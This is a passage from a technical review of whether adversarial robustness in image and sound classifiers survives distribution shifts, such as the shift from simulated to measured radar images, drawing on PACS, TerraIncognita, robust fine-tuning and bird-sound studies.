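On the unseen PACS domains, an ordinarily trained network had a robust accuracy of 0.34%, and one trained adversarially on the other styles had 56.69%. This gain of about 56 points is what Alhamoud and colleagues mean by generalizing. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 76.00% on the styles it was trained on, so it lost about 19 points on the unseen domains. That loss is what Li and colleagues mean by degrading, and it is close to their average loss of 18 points on CIFAR-10.

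Both conclusions also follow from the linear relation. The slope is positive, so a network that is more robust on familiar data tends to be more robust on new data. But the line lies below the line of equal accuracy, so robustness is lower on new data. When Alhamoud and colleagues replaced PGD training with TRADES, robust accuracy rose on both the seen and unseen domains of all five datasets. On TerraIncognita, though, it rose 5.8 points on the seen domains and only 1.5 points on the unseen one.

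PGD training lowered clean accuracy on the unseen domain in all five datasets, the opposite of the effect in the radar experiments. Accuracy fell from 80.24% to 75.29% on PACS and from 44.10% to 27.53% on TerraIncognita. As with VisDA, the reason may be the loss of useful features from the ImageNet weights.

### Visual similarity did not predict how much robustness carried over

Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether certified robustness, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, carries over best between images that look alike. The basic method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most frequent prediction. If that prediction is common enough, no perturbation smaller than a certain size, the certified radius, can change it. The team used a variant that gives similar guarantees against shifting or resizing the image.

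They measured visual similarity with FID, which compares the statistics of a standard network's features on two sets of images. Photographs differed most from the other three PACS styles, with an FID of 34.3, yet robustness transferred best to photographs. For shifted images, the average certified radius was slightly larger on photographs than on the styles used in training.

This evidence is thin because it covers only four styles and concerns shifts and changes of size, not pixel attacks. Photographs may also just be easier to recognize, particularly for a network that started from ImageNet weights. The result does agree with Sehwag and colleagues' experiments on generated images, in which the usual measures of image quality failed to rank the generators by the robustness they produced. A radar developer therefore shouldn't choose between simulators only by how realistic their images look.

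### Keeping robustness while fine-tuning on new data

A developer who obtains a few labeled measured images could fine-tune a robust recognizer trained in simulation by continuing its training on those images. Ordinary fine-tuning takes little compute but can undo the robustness. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* describes two ways to avoid this. The developer can freeze the robust layers that extract features and train only a new classifier on top of them, or retrain the whole network with lifelong-learning techniques, which keep a network from forgetting what it learned earlier.

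*CARTL* (2021) reports experiments on how many layers to retrain when moving robust networks from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and from CIFAR-10 to images of house numbers. With too little retraining, clean accuracy was poor, which also limited robust accuracy. Retraining the last few layers improved both. Retraining more layers than that involved a trade-off between accuracy on the new task and inherited robustness.

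In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), robust accuracy at first rose with clean accuracy, then peaked and declined as fine-tuning continued. Methods that adjusted information-rich middle layers, such as the attention layers, balanced clean and robust accuracy better than retraining all layers or only the outermost ones. Accuracy on unfamiliar but unattacked images stayed fairly stable and followed clean accuracy, so a developer who monitored only those two figures would miss the decline in robustness. It is safer to attack a few held-out measured images periodically during fine-tuning and stop when robust accuracy peaks.

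A theoretical result suggests that fine-tuning may not always be necessary. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyzes a simplified network that adapts to a new task from labeled examples supplied with the input, without changing its weights. After adversarial training on many related tasks, the network can approach the best possible robustness on a new task using only unperturbed examples. Ordinary training cannot achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The proof covers data drawn from bell-shaped clusters, so it provides little direct evidence about radar images.

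None of these experiments used radar images. An obvious test would be to fine-tune on about 40 measured SAMPLE images, the number that brought a large gain in clean accuracy.

### Bird sounds: better clean accuracy, almost no robustness

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, studied a change of data similar to the one from simulation to measurement. They trained networks on selected recordings, mostly of single birds calling clearly, and tested them on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, where the calls of different species overlap and the background is noisy. The networks received each recording as a spectrogram, an image of how the sound's frequencies vary over time.

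Adversarial training improved clean accuracy, as it did in radar. The team measured accuracy with class mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each species equal weight. Averaged over seven field datasets, it rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for a ConvNeXt network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which compares sounds with learned examples. The largest gain was on an especially noisy dataset, where AudioProtoPNet improved from 0.25 to 0.32.

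The gains tended to be larger where the field recordings differed more from the training recordings. The rank correlation was 0.43 for standard adversarial training and 0.75 for a version that attacks the network's internal features. With only seven datasets, even a correlation of 0.75 could be due to chance.

Adversarial training used a budget of 0.1, measured on standardized spectrograms. When Heinrich and colleagues attacked the networks on field recordings with 10-step PGD and a budget of 0.05, every network kept less than 1% of its performance. With a budget of 0.01, the adversarially trained networks kept 10% and 15%, compared with 2% and 3% after ordinary training. A weaker attack, aimed at the internal features, would have made the networks look much more robust. AudioProtoPNet kept 56% of its performance under that attack at a budget of 0.05.

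The cause may be training with one-step FGSM attacks, which does not always protect against PGD. Heinrich and colleagues don't give the corresponding results for attacks on new recordings of the kind used in training, so it is unclear whether the networks lost their robustness in the field or never had much. Camus and colleagues also trained their radar recognizers with one-step attacks, so the bird results are another reason not to assume those recognizers are robust.

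### How far these results apply to radar

One obstacle to applying these results to radar is the size of the change in data. The CIFAR-10 networks in the first table kept about four fifths of their clean accuracy, but plain ResNet18 networks trained on simulated radar images reached only about 24% to 64% accuracy on measured ones. For such recognizers, TerraIncognita is the closer comparison, and networks tested there lost nearly all their robust accuracy. The best recent radar recognizers reach about 87% on MSTAR, so the milder changes may be more relevant to them. Even among those milder changes, robust accuracy fell much more than clean accuracy on Camelyon17, where the clean drop was small.

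Photograph datasets also have far more training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 and ImageNet over a million, compared with 806 simulated images in the usual SAMPLE split. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, adding generated images to CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% on the original test data and from 35.9% to 42.8% on the changed data. Adding real photographs instead had almost the same effect. The generator was trained on real photographs, though, so simulated images may not help as much.

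Photographs also differ from radar images in having no speckle and a much smaller brightness range. Corrupting a photograph does not introduce anything like a false corner in a 3D model. If adversarial training makes a network rely more on false echoes, robust accuracy on measured radar images could fall further than the photograph results suggest.

Alhamoud and colleagues trained on several domains, whereas most radar developers use one simulator. A developer with both MOCEM and Salsa could adversarially train a recognizer on images from one and attack it on images from the other. The drop in robust accuracy would probably be smaller than the drop on measured images, since the two simulators share many simplifications and may use the same faulty 3D models.
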